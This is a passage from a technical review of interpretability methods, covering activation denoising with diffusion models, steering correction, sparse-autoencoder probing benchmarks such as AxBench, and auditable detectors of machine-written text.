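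Researchers usually have many more activations than dimensions, which makes weak directions easier to find. A direction is detectable if its signal variance is above √β σ². In a layer of 768 dimensions, this threshold is 10% of the noise variance with 76,800 activations and less than 3% with a million. With unlimited data, the estimated directions become exact, and the optimal rule multiplies each coefficient by v/(v + σ²), where v is the signal variance along that direction. The same rule applies to a single noisy coefficient whose true values follow a Gaussian distribution.

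### High variance is a poor guide to content

The noise in this model has no structure, whereas interference depends on which features occur together. *ScreeNOT* (Donoho, Gavish and Romanov, 2020) extends the threshold to correlated noise, even if the correlations are unknown. It still treats the low-rank part as signal and everything else as noise, though in a network both parts can contain features.

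The strongest component may also contain little of interest. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines a vision model whose first principal component accounts for 96% of the variance. An autoencoder left 1.3% of the total variance unexplained, but 34% of the content variance. These figures are consistent with content meaning everything outside the first component. Keeping only that component would therefore explain 96% of the variance while discarding nearly all the content.

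*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that a few dimensions of the protein models ESM3 and AlphaFold3, unlike those of GPT-2, have large, nearly constant values on every input. These dimensions would dominate the decomposition unless the average is subtracted first.

### More features than components

A matrix with m rows has at most m perpendicular components, so it cannot have one for each feature in superposition. In the example of three directions in the plane, if the features are independent and equally variable, the activations have the same variance along every direction, so principal component analysis cannot single out any feature's direction. Keeping only the horizontal component also makes features 2 and 3 indistinguishable, because both contribute −0.5 to it.

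Truncation also increases interference between the features that remain. In the invented layer of 768 dimensions with 34 active features, the interference on an absent feature had a standard deviation of about 0.21. If we keep 384 components and the feature directions are random, each direction loses about half its squared length. After rescaling to restore the signal to 1, the standard deviation rises to √(34/384), or about 0.30. No later threshold can recover the information in the dropped dimensions.

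Low-rank methods are more useful for finding a subspace than for separating the features inside it. For example, if researchers vary only the weekday in a sentence, two components might capture a circle formed by the activations for the seven days. The researchers still couldn't tell from those components whether the model uses the circle as one feature or as seven.

*The Truth is in There* (2023) proposed applying rank reduction to the weights of trained language models, replacing matrices in selected layers with low-rank versions to improve reasoning. If performance on a task improved, that would mean the discarded part of the weights was harmful for that task, though it may be useful for others. The improvement would not identify any features.

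### Training on artificial noise

A denoiser can also learn from examples, because it is easy to add noise to a clean vector and train a network to undo it. Denoising autoencoders have long worked this way. Poole, Sohl-Dickstein and Ganguli (2014), in *Analyzing noise in autoencoders and deep networks*, show that the choice of noise can bring sparsity back in. If the decoder is linear and each hidden unit hᵢ receives Gaussian noise with variance hᵢ, the expected squared error increases by

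Σ hᵢ‖wᵢ‖²

where wᵢ is the unit's decoder direction. For directions of length 1 and non-negative units, this is an L1 penalty with λ = 1. Noise on the input does not impose this penalty.

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, used input noise to train diffusion models on activations. They collected one billion activations from web text, all from the residual stream at the middle layer of a Llama model. After standardising each entry to mean 0 and variance 1, they mixed every activation z₀ with Gaussian noise ε:

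z_t = (1 − t)z₀ + tε

Here t is a random number between 0 and 1. The network receives z_t and t, and learns to predict the velocity u = ε − z₀ by minimising the squared error. Since z₀ = z_t − tu, predicting the velocity is equivalent to estimating the clean activation. Many combinations of activation and noise could have produced the same z_t, so the network can keep its error low only by learning which activations are common.

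To generate an activation, the procedure starts from pure noise at t = 1 and moves towards t = 0 in small steps. Each step from t to t′ computes

z_t′ = z_t + û(t′ − t)

where û is the predicted velocity. The network is a stack of MLP blocks and processes one token's activation at a time. For Llama 1B, the smallest version had 0.5 billion parameters and the largest had 3.3 billion, more than the language model itself. The longest training run took 5.6 days on one GPU.

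The loss fell smoothly with the amount of training computation C, following the fitted law

L(C) = 0.52 + 435.1 C^(−0.169)

Halving the distance between the loss and its floor of 0.52 takes about 60 times as much computation. The largest run used about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter per activation, and the formula gives a loss of 0.76 for that amount. A denoiser that treated every entry as an independent Gaussian would have a loss of about 1.57. The trained network has therefore learned a great deal of structure, but this comparison does not show how much of it is correlations, which a linear method could also use, and how much is more complicated patterns.

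### How realistic the activations are

Luo and colleagues compared 50,000 generated activations with real ones using the Fréchet distance, where lower is better. The lower bound in the table is the distance between two samples of real activations, and the numbers in brackets are parameter counts.

| Language model | Lower bound | Sparse autoencoder | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.22 | 1.99 (0.1 billion) | 0.53 (3.3 billion) |
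| Llama 8B | 2.60 | 6.91 (1.0 billion) | 5.93 (3.4 billion) |

The smallest diffusion model for Llama 1B, with 0.5 billion parameters, scored 0.68, so size alone probably doesn't explain its advantage there. On Llama 8B, the improvement over the autoencoder is much smaller.

Luo and colleagues point out that the test favours the autoencoder, which reconstructs real activations while the diffusion model starts from noise. But even unbiased reconstructions vary less than the originals, and the Fréchet distance penalises this loss of variance. This favours the diffusion model, which is trained to match the whole distribution.

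The distance also depends only on the mean and covariance of each set of activations. Random Gaussian vectors with the right mean and covariance would score close to the lower bound, even if they produced nonsense when inserted into a language model. The other check, a plot of the first two principal components, is weak too, because autoencoder reconstructions also looked realistic in it.

### Passing activations through the denoiser

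In a more demanding test, Luo and colleagues replaced Llama 8B's activations with denoised versions. They mixed each real activation with an equal amount of noise (t = 0.5), removed the noise in 20 steps, and put the result back into the model. This raised the prediction loss by 0.051, compared with 0.198 for an autoencoder's reconstructions. On the instruction-tuned version of Llama 8B, which neither method had been trained on, the increases were 0.086 and 0.222.

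Luo and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder loses accuracy in exchange for sparsity, whereas the denoiser returns slightly altered but realistic activations. The difference could also come from how much information each method lets through. With equal parts signal and noise, a standardised activation of 4,096 entries can transmit at most about 2,048 bits. An autoencoder with 50 of 131,072 latents active, for example, would need about 640 bits to record which latents are active and another 400 to store their strengths at 8 bits each. Real activations probably do not reach the 2,048-bit limit, but the experiment did not make the two methods' limits equal. The denoiser also had more than three times as many parameters as the autoencoder.

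A fairer comparison would vary the noise and the number of active latents until both methods transmitted the same amount of information. It should also include a linear denoiser that shrinks principal components at the same noise level. Without that baseline, we cannot tell how much of the low loss requires a diffusion model.

### Correcting steered activations

Steering adds a direction to the activations to change a model's behaviour. A large addition can produce activations unlike any the model normally computes, and its text then becomes repetitive or incoherent. Luo and colleagues use the denoiser to repair these activations:

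1. Add the steering direction to the activation and standardise the result.
2. Mix it with Gaussian noise at t = 0.5.
3. Remove the noise in 20 steps.
4. Restore the original scale and average.

The added noise hides small departures from typical activations, and the denoiser replaces them with typical values. A strong steering direction should partly survive this process. Adding more noise lets the denoiser correct more but preserves less of the input.

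The correction improved the trade-off between steering effect and fluency for 500 autoencoder directions, for sentiment, and for three character traits (evil, sycophantic and prone to hallucination). In one example, the model was steered toward positive sentiment while completing a sentence about a government's plans. Ordinary steering at strength 1.2 produced a number with an endless run of zeros, while corrected steering at strength 1.6 produced a plan for a 1,000 km railway. The two settings had the same average fluency score.

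As in this example, corrected steering often needed a larger addition than uncorrected steering to reach the same fluency score. This suggests that the denoiser removes some of the intended change along with the damage, so the fair comparison is at equal fluency rather than equal strength. Denoising helped most when the added direction was at least as long as the average activation. Weaker steering does less damage. Denoisers trained with more computation also gave better sentiment steering.

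The correction treats each token separately, so a sequence of individually plausible activations may still be implausible as a whole. Hinjos and Urcelay (2026), in *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, found a similar limitation in a protein language model. They trained the same type of denoiser on ESM-2, which predicts amino acids in protein sequences, and steered ESM-2 towards higher or lower hydrophobicity, charge and instability. Steering up and down had almost the same effect without correction, except at the greatest strength, but the effects differed clearly for all three properties when the correction was applied.

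The benefit to the activations did not last. Hinjos and Urcelay replaced 10% of a protein's amino acids at a time for 30 rounds, then ran the finished sequence through ESM-2 again. Its activations were no more typical than those from uncorrected steering. With or without the correction, a separate model's confidence that the proteins would fold dropped to the same mediocre level. They blame the extensive rewriting rather than the denoiser. They measure typicality by the denoiser's own loss, so an improvement immediately after correction is weak evidence that the activation has become realistic by any independent standard.

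They also steered by fixing the value of one autoencoder latent. The correction consistently helped only with helices, which depend on nearby amino acids. The latent for zinc fingers detected them very well, with an F1 of 0.907, but steering with it never produced one.

### What single units reveal

The denoiser's internal units can also serve as features. Luo and colleagues tested them on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a named athlete plays baseball. For each task, they selected the unit that worked best on validation data and measured its AUC, the probability that it scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level. Hinjos and Urcelay ran a similar test with 110 annotated properties of amino acids.

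| Source of the unit | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | ESM-2, 8 million parameters | ESM-2, 650 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Residual stream | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| MLP neuron | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Denoiser | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

On Llama 8B, the denoiser had 98,304 units to choose from, fewer than the autoencoder's 131,072 latents, so a larger choice of units is not the main reason for the denoiser's lead.

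The denoiser helps by concentrating information about a concept into one unit. It cannot add information that was missing from the activations, because its only inputs are the activation and random noise. When Luo and colleagues let probes use all the units, the probes scored 0.94 on both the denoiser and the original Llama 8B activations, compared with 0.90 on the autoencoder.

Hinjos and Urcelay reached the same conclusion by testing whether an autoencoder already contained the information in the denoiser's best units. On the smaller ESM-2, a weighted sum of the autoencoder's latents explained a median of 76% of the variance in those units. A probe using up to 20 latents matched the denoiser on 94 of the 104 properties where the denoiser had beaten the best single latent. On ten continuous properties of whole proteins, such as molecular weight, the denoiser led on the smaller model but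 not on the larger one.

### A plausible activation can be the wrong one

Suppose that a feature's value is always 1 or −1, each equally often, and that the rest of the activation doesn't help predict it. After mixing with noise at t = 0.5, an ideal denoiser returns exactly 1 or −1, so its output is always plausible, but the noise reverses the sign in 16% of cases. At t = 0.2, the noise reverses the sign in about 0.003% of cases, but the denoiser can correct less of the damage from steering.

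Denoising is especially likely to lose features with little variance. If activations followed a Gaussian distribution, the output at t = 0.5 would preserve a share v/(v + 1) of the variation along a principal component with standardised variance v. This is 99% when v is 100 and 1% when v is 0.01. The denoiser would replace the rest with random variation of the right size. Real activations have more structure, which can help to recover weak features, and the small rise in Llama's prediction loss suggests that most of the information used to predict ordinary text survives. But because that loss is an average over ordinary text, it would barely reflect damage to rare features.

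Even without steering, the correction changed the measured properties of the proteins, and Hinjos and Urcelay had to subtract this shift from their results. A denoiser moves unusual activations towards common ones, whether they come from damage or from an unusual input. Someone looking for rare behaviour might therefore lose the signal. Luo and colleagues suggest using a high diffusion loss to flag unusual activations instead of correcting them, but they leave this for future work.

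The denoiser also returns a whole vector rather than a list of features and their values. Comparing the input and output shows what changed, but the difference mixes corrected errors with random replacements. Naming the parts of that difference still requires probes, a dictionary or some other method.

*UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the random noise and adds text descriptions. Its network predicts the velocity from a noisy activation and a text such as "Be helpful". To edit an activation, the method runs the denoising steps backwards under a description of the activation's current state, then forwards under the desired description. If the two descriptions are the same and the steps are small enough, this returns the original activation. On three language models, UniSteer produced the strongest character traits of the methods compared, though the scores counted only responses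 above a set level of coherence.

They also use the network to choose the label that best describes an activation. For each label, they run the steps backwards and forwards under that label, then choose the label whose result is closest to the original activation. With exact steps, the result would match the original for every label, so any difference between labels comes from numerical error. That error may still depend on how well a label fits, but it doesn't directly measure how probable the activation is under that label.

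## Does decomposing activations help to detect or steer concepts?

A more direct test of a decomposition is whether it helps with common practical tasks such as detection, which means deciding from an activation whether a concept is present, and steering. Both have measurable outcomes and low-compute baselines that need no dictionary. A sparse autoencoder could help by removing noise, so that a known concept becomes easier to read or add, or by suggesting concepts that nobody had thought to look for.

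### Detecting a concept that has a name

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, including one on whether a headline appeared on a front page. Their main experiments used the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, its Gemma Scope autoencoders, and the activation at the last token of each text.

The latent probes used sparse probing, usually logistic regression on 16 or 128 latents. They were compared with probes trained directly on the activations, which used logistic regression (with and without principal components), nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees or a small neural network.

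With so many datasets, latent probes will score best on some of them by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tested whether adding latent probes to the available methods helps on average. For each dataset, they chose the method with the highest AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on test data, once with latent probes among the options and once without. With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, they chose a latent probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding latent probes slightly lowered the average test AUC.

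Difficult conditions should suit latents better. If a few latents represent the concept, a classifier restricted to them has fewer ways to fit accidents in a small or faulty sample. The researchers tried four such conditions:

| Condition | What varied | Result for latent probes |
|---|---|---|
| Few labels | 2 to 1,024 training examples | no average gain |
| Imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | no average gain |
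| Label noise | up to half of the training labels flipped | no better than logistic regression |
| Changed data | 8 datasets with altered test texts, such as translations | often worse than logistic regression |

One latent shows how detection failed when the data changed. It detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English sentences but only 0.64 in French ones, because it covered only part of the concept and did not activate on the French phrase. Discarding latents that a language model judged irrelevant to the task recovered little of the lost performance. Ordinary probes also outperformed latents on the synthetic benchmark, where the true features were known.

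Earlier work at Anthropic had found a small advantage for latents. Kantamneni and colleagues also found one when they took each latent's highest value across all the tokens in a text. This raised the latent probes' win rate across 60 datasets from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the competing probes still used only the last token. When the researchers added a competing probe that learns which tokens to use, the latent probes' win rate fell to 8.7%.

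They also compared eight autoencoder designs from 2023 and 2024. Newer designs did slightly better at probing, but the trend was not statistically significant. Their post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* concludes that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on useful tasks.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had a similar result in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in user prompts that differed from the training examples. Because of this and parallel work, the team lowered the priority of fundamental research on sparse autoencoders. A team member told the interpretability researcher Sam Marks in an online exchange that no single experiment had led to the decision. Several other applications had also failed, including unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge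 from a model, and problems such as absorption had accumulated.

### Would a perfect dictionary do better?

Marks doubts that these experiments test the dictionary at all. He expects that even an autoencoder that split activations perfectly into understandable concepts might not produce probes that generalise much better. The experiments rest on the assumption that a classifier generalises better when it depends on only a few concepts, which could be false for every dictionary.

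A more basic reason to expect little gain is that latents, like the diffusion denoiser's units, cannot contain information that the activation lacks. With enough clean labels, a linear probe can learn to cancel interference without the autoencoder, at least for the one concept it has to detect. The autoencoder's denoising is then redundant, but it still introduces errors.

Another participant in the discussion suggested that the model's concept of harmful intent may differ slightly from the benchmark's. If so, a latent that matched the model's concept exactly would score worse than a probe trained on the benchmark's labels. A fairer test might be how well each predicts the model's own behaviour, such as whether the model will refuse a request.

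The DeepMind team member replied to Marks that a small deficit would have been acceptable, but that a large one suggests the autoencoder did not find the right concept, unless harmful intent is not a single concept in the model. Neither argument is a reason to prefer latents when labels are available. In these experiments, removing noise did not reliably improve detection of a named concept from labelled examples.

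### The AxBench comparison

Steering is a harder test than detection because the direction has to change the model's output. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on the same concepts. It covered two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models and drew 500 concepts per layer from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so every concept came with a latent that supposedly represented it.

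For each concept, a language model wrote 144 training examples, half of which contained the concept, and about 72 test examples. Some test examples used a related word in a different sense, to catch methods that respond to the word alone.

In the steering test, the model answered ordinary instructions while each method pushed it towards the concept. Another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero. Wu and colleagues used five instructions to choose the steering strength and five others to measure the result.

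| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Prompting means asking the model to include the concept. LoRA trains small additions to the model's weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a single direction for both detecting and steering a concept. Difference in means takes the average activation of examples with the concept and subtracts the average of those without it.

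Choosing a latent by the training labels, rather than by its automatic description, fixed most of the method's weakness in detection but did not improve steering. The automatic descriptions were therefore a large part of the detection problem. However, counting words did almost as well at detection, so a method can do well on this test with little information from the activations.

The linear probe is the clearest case of good detection with poor steering, and overlapping features can explain why. In the earlier example with the directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the encoder weights (1, −1.33) picked out feature 1 alone because they cancelled the interference from feature 2. But steering by adding (1, −1.33) to an activation adds 2.78 times the first feature direction and also makes a large unwanted change by subtracting 2.22 times the second.

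That explanation does not apply to the latents, because AxBench steers with their decoder directions, which are meant for writing to the activations. Wu and colleagues accept that the latents perform poorly partly because their automatic descriptions often concern single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. Developers also trained these models to follow instructions, which gives prompting an advantage that no dictionary can easily match.

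### Choosing latents by their effects

A latent that responds to a concept in the input may have little influence on the output. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) score each latent separately on how well it captures a pattern in the input and on whether it has an understandable effect on the output. Few latents score highly on both. Discarding latents with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective, which Arad and colleagues describe as competitive with supervised methods. This gain comes from choosing better latents from the dictionary, without making their directions any cleaner.

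Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic descriptions with tags people had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They measured how well each latent's activity predicted each tag, using a version of F1 that gives heavy weight to false alarms. For a tag on 1% of the posts, one false alarm counts about ten times as much as one miss. They then removed latents with very low output scores and kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs from each site.

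On several sites, the selected latents steered the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 about as well as AxBench's LoRA result, but less well than prompting. The LoRA comparison is not direct, because Stack Exchange tags are simpler than AxBench's concepts, and prompting also scored higher with the tags. Selecting the 50 best pairs from a site is also easier than finding a latent for every concept on a fixed list. Jørgensen and Hansen cite another difference, that they tuned the steering strength separately for each latent, but Wu and colleagues also describe tuning it for each concept.

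The output score made only a modest difference in these experiments, far less than the two- to threefold gain that Arad and colleagues found. Perhaps matching latents to human tags had already removed most of the ineffective ones. The selected latents steered better than random ones even under their original automatic descriptions, which supports this explanation.

Choosing only the highest-scoring latents can also miss useful ones. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that latents whose directions resemble a probe's direction tend to steer about equally well, and suggests adding these neighbouring latents to the selection. Feature splitting would produce such neighbours.

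Steering with even a well-chosen latent can push the activation too far from normal. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" to the model. The diffusion correction of Luo and colleagues reduces some of this damage by removing noise, but it acts after someone has chosen the direction.

### Denoising a concept vector

Difference in means steered better than latents on AxBench, but its direction contains noise of its own. If Δᵢ is the difference in the average value of feature i between the positive and negative examples, the vector is

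v = Δ₁d₁ + Δ₂d₂ + … + Δₙdₙ

plus any difference in the part that the features do not explain. Ideally, only the intended concept would have a nonzero Δ. Others differ by chance in a finite sample, or because the two sets differ in some systematic way, for example if the positive reviews are also longer. More examples reduce the chance differences but leave the systematic ones.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, use an autoencoder to clean up the examples before computing the vector:

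1. Record the activation at the last token of each positive and negative example, and encode it into latents.
2. Score each latent by the difference between its two class averages, divided by the sum of its variances within the two classes.
3. Select the k latents with the highest scores and multiply their values by a factor m, between 10 and 100. Leave all other latents unchanged.
4. Decode the result and add back the original reconstruction error.
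5. Compute a difference in means, or train a linear probe, on the rebuilt activations, and steer with the resulting vector.

The method therefore amplifies the selected latents but does not discard the rest. Since the decoder is linear, the new difference in means is

v′ = v + (m − 1) Σ Δzⱼdⱼ, summed over the selected latents

where Δzⱼ is the difference in latent j's averages and dⱼ is its decoder direction. Suppose v consists of a concept part and an irrelevant part, perpendicular and each of length 1, and the selected latents contain half of the concept part and none of the irrelevant part. With m = 10, the concept part grows to 5.5 and the irrelevant part stays at 1. The vector's cosine similarity with the concept rises from 0.71 to 0.98.

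The score in step 2 does not distinguish a concept from other systematic differences, so a latent for long reviews could receive the same amplification. The score also depends on scale. If one latent's values are all one-tenth of another's, its score is ten times higher.

Zhao and colleagues tested six concepts, including sycophancy, willingness to accept modification, and the sentiment of product reviews. The success rate is the number of additional answers that show the desired behaviour after steering, divided by the number of test prompts (50). The averages below are calculated from the published results.

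| Model | Vector | Range of gains, in percentage points | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Linear probe | 4 to 14 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Difference in means | 2 to 16 | 6.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Linear probe | 0 to 14 | 3.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Difference in means | −2 to 4 | 1.0 |

With 50 prompts, a gain of two percentage points is one more successful answer. At a success rate of about 20%, the difference between two independent results has a standard error of roughly eight points, so most of the individual gains could be luck. All twelve comparisons on Llama favour the method, which luck alone would rarely produce. But the method also had more chances to do well, because the researchers tried up to 35 combinations of k and m on Llama, settings that the ordinary vectors do not need. They don't mention using separate prompts to choose among these combinations. On Gemma they tried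 fewer values of k, and the gains were smaller.

Zhao and colleagues found better evidence that the selection matters by reversing the experiment and amplifying the latents outside the selection. Steering generally became less successful as they increased the amplification, though for some settings it hardly changed. The method is meant to improve steering by removing noise, and the results are consistent with that. They would be more convincing with fixed settings, new prompts and a comparison with asking the model for the behaviour.

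### Finding concepts that nobody named

All these tests begin with a named concept, and often with labelled examples of it. A sparse autoencoder learns its directions without either, which its defenders consider its main strength. A probe for sentiment, by contrast, will never reveal an unexpected fault in a dataset.

Kantamneni and colleagues used latents to find faults in two datasets. One latent responded to ungrammatical sentences but often did not match the labels in CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Many of the sentences where they differed were in fact ungrammatical, and a majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of a sample of 1,000 labels. Another latent separated human from ChatGPT texts in a second dataset with an AUC of 0.82, although it responded mainly to full stops. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, while the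 human texts more often ended in a space.

The researchers later found both faults with logistic regression by looking at the sentences on which it disagreed with the labels and the tokens in a large text collection to which it responded most strongly. The latents were therefore convenient but not necessary for finding these faults. Latents may have a larger advantage when a dataset has several unrelated quirks, because a single probe merges the quirks into one direction while a dictionary can list them separately.

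The dictionary also doesn't have to be as accurate for this use as it does for explaining the model. Anyone can check whether ChatGPT texts end in full stops by counting, so the finding holds even if the latent doesn't match a real feature of the network. In another 2025 study, Movva and colleagues used latents to propose properties of text that predict an outcome. They used one latent to link mentions of surprise or shock to higher engagement with news, and another to link mentions of food safety to lower restaurant ratings.

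The usefulness of this is still disputed. The DeepMind team member agreed that the best applications of autoencoders are in discovery, but was unsure whether those applications justify making autoencoders the field's main focus. Another participant asked whether autoencoders lead to better hypotheses than methods that don't use the model's internals. Marks acknowledged that searching the training data by meaning had competed well with autoencoders in an exercise where teams looked for a model's hidden flaw.

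Marks himself attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to unexpected discoveries. He puts more weight on cases where someone knows the concept but has no data that isolates it. For example, a classifier might infer people's professions from biographies partly by their gender, and the training data might contain no examples that separate profession from gender. A person could read the descriptions of the latents and switch off those related to gender, without gender labels. In an experiment on this example, deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well.

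### Text detectors that people can inspect

Detecting machine-written text involves discovery, and success at the task can be measured. Schools and publishers use AI text detectors to make decisions about people, who may want to know why a detector flagged their text. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) build a detector whose inputs have readable descriptions.

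The method uses autoencoders at four layers of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and takes each latent's highest value in a document. A language model writes a short description of each latent from ten documents, then uses that description to predict how strongly the latent responds to 50 other documents. The method keeps only latents whose predicted and actual strengths have a rank correlation of at least 0.7. A logistic regression with an L1 penalty then combines the remaining latents. Its score is a weighted sum, so a reader can list the latents that contributed most to a decision, with their descriptions.

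The training data, from a shared task called COLING, covers 41 language models. The table gives the AUC on texts similar to the training data, on the harder COLING test set and on a separate benchmark called RAID. All the latent detectors in the table use the description filter.

| Detector | Similar texts | COLING test | RAID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 fine-tuned as a detector | 0.998 | 0.856 | 0.936 |
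| Statistics of writing style | 0.819 | 0.777 | 0.775 |
| Latents of the original Gemma 2 | 0.952 | 0.882 | 0.930 |
| The same, with autoencoders adapted to the texts | 0.969 | 0.953 | 0.945 |
| Latents of the fine-tuned Gemma 2 | 0.992 | 0.824 | 0.920 |

The fine-tuned model was best on familiar texts but lost much of its accuracy on the COLING test set. With a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of human texts, it detected 53% of the machine-written texts in that set, compared with 89% for the adapted autoencoders. The description filter had almost no effect on the adapted autoencoders' performance, but without adaptation it lowered the AUC on the COLING test set from 0.942 to 0.882.

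The better results on new texts may come from leaving the model unchanged rather than from the decomposition. The successful versions all used the original model, and latents of the fine-tuned model did even worse on new texts than the fine-tuned model itself. An ordinary probe on the original model's activations would test this, but the baselines do not include one. Given how such probes performed on the 113 datasets, it might do just as well.

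Unlike the competing methods, however, the latents supply a list of candidate properties that people can read, check and challenge. An ordinary probe doesn't show which properties of a text it relies on. A good description doesn't guarantee a fair detector, because "ends in a full stop" would easily pass the filter. But someone who read that description could recognise the flaw and remove the latent before anyone used the detector to make accusations.
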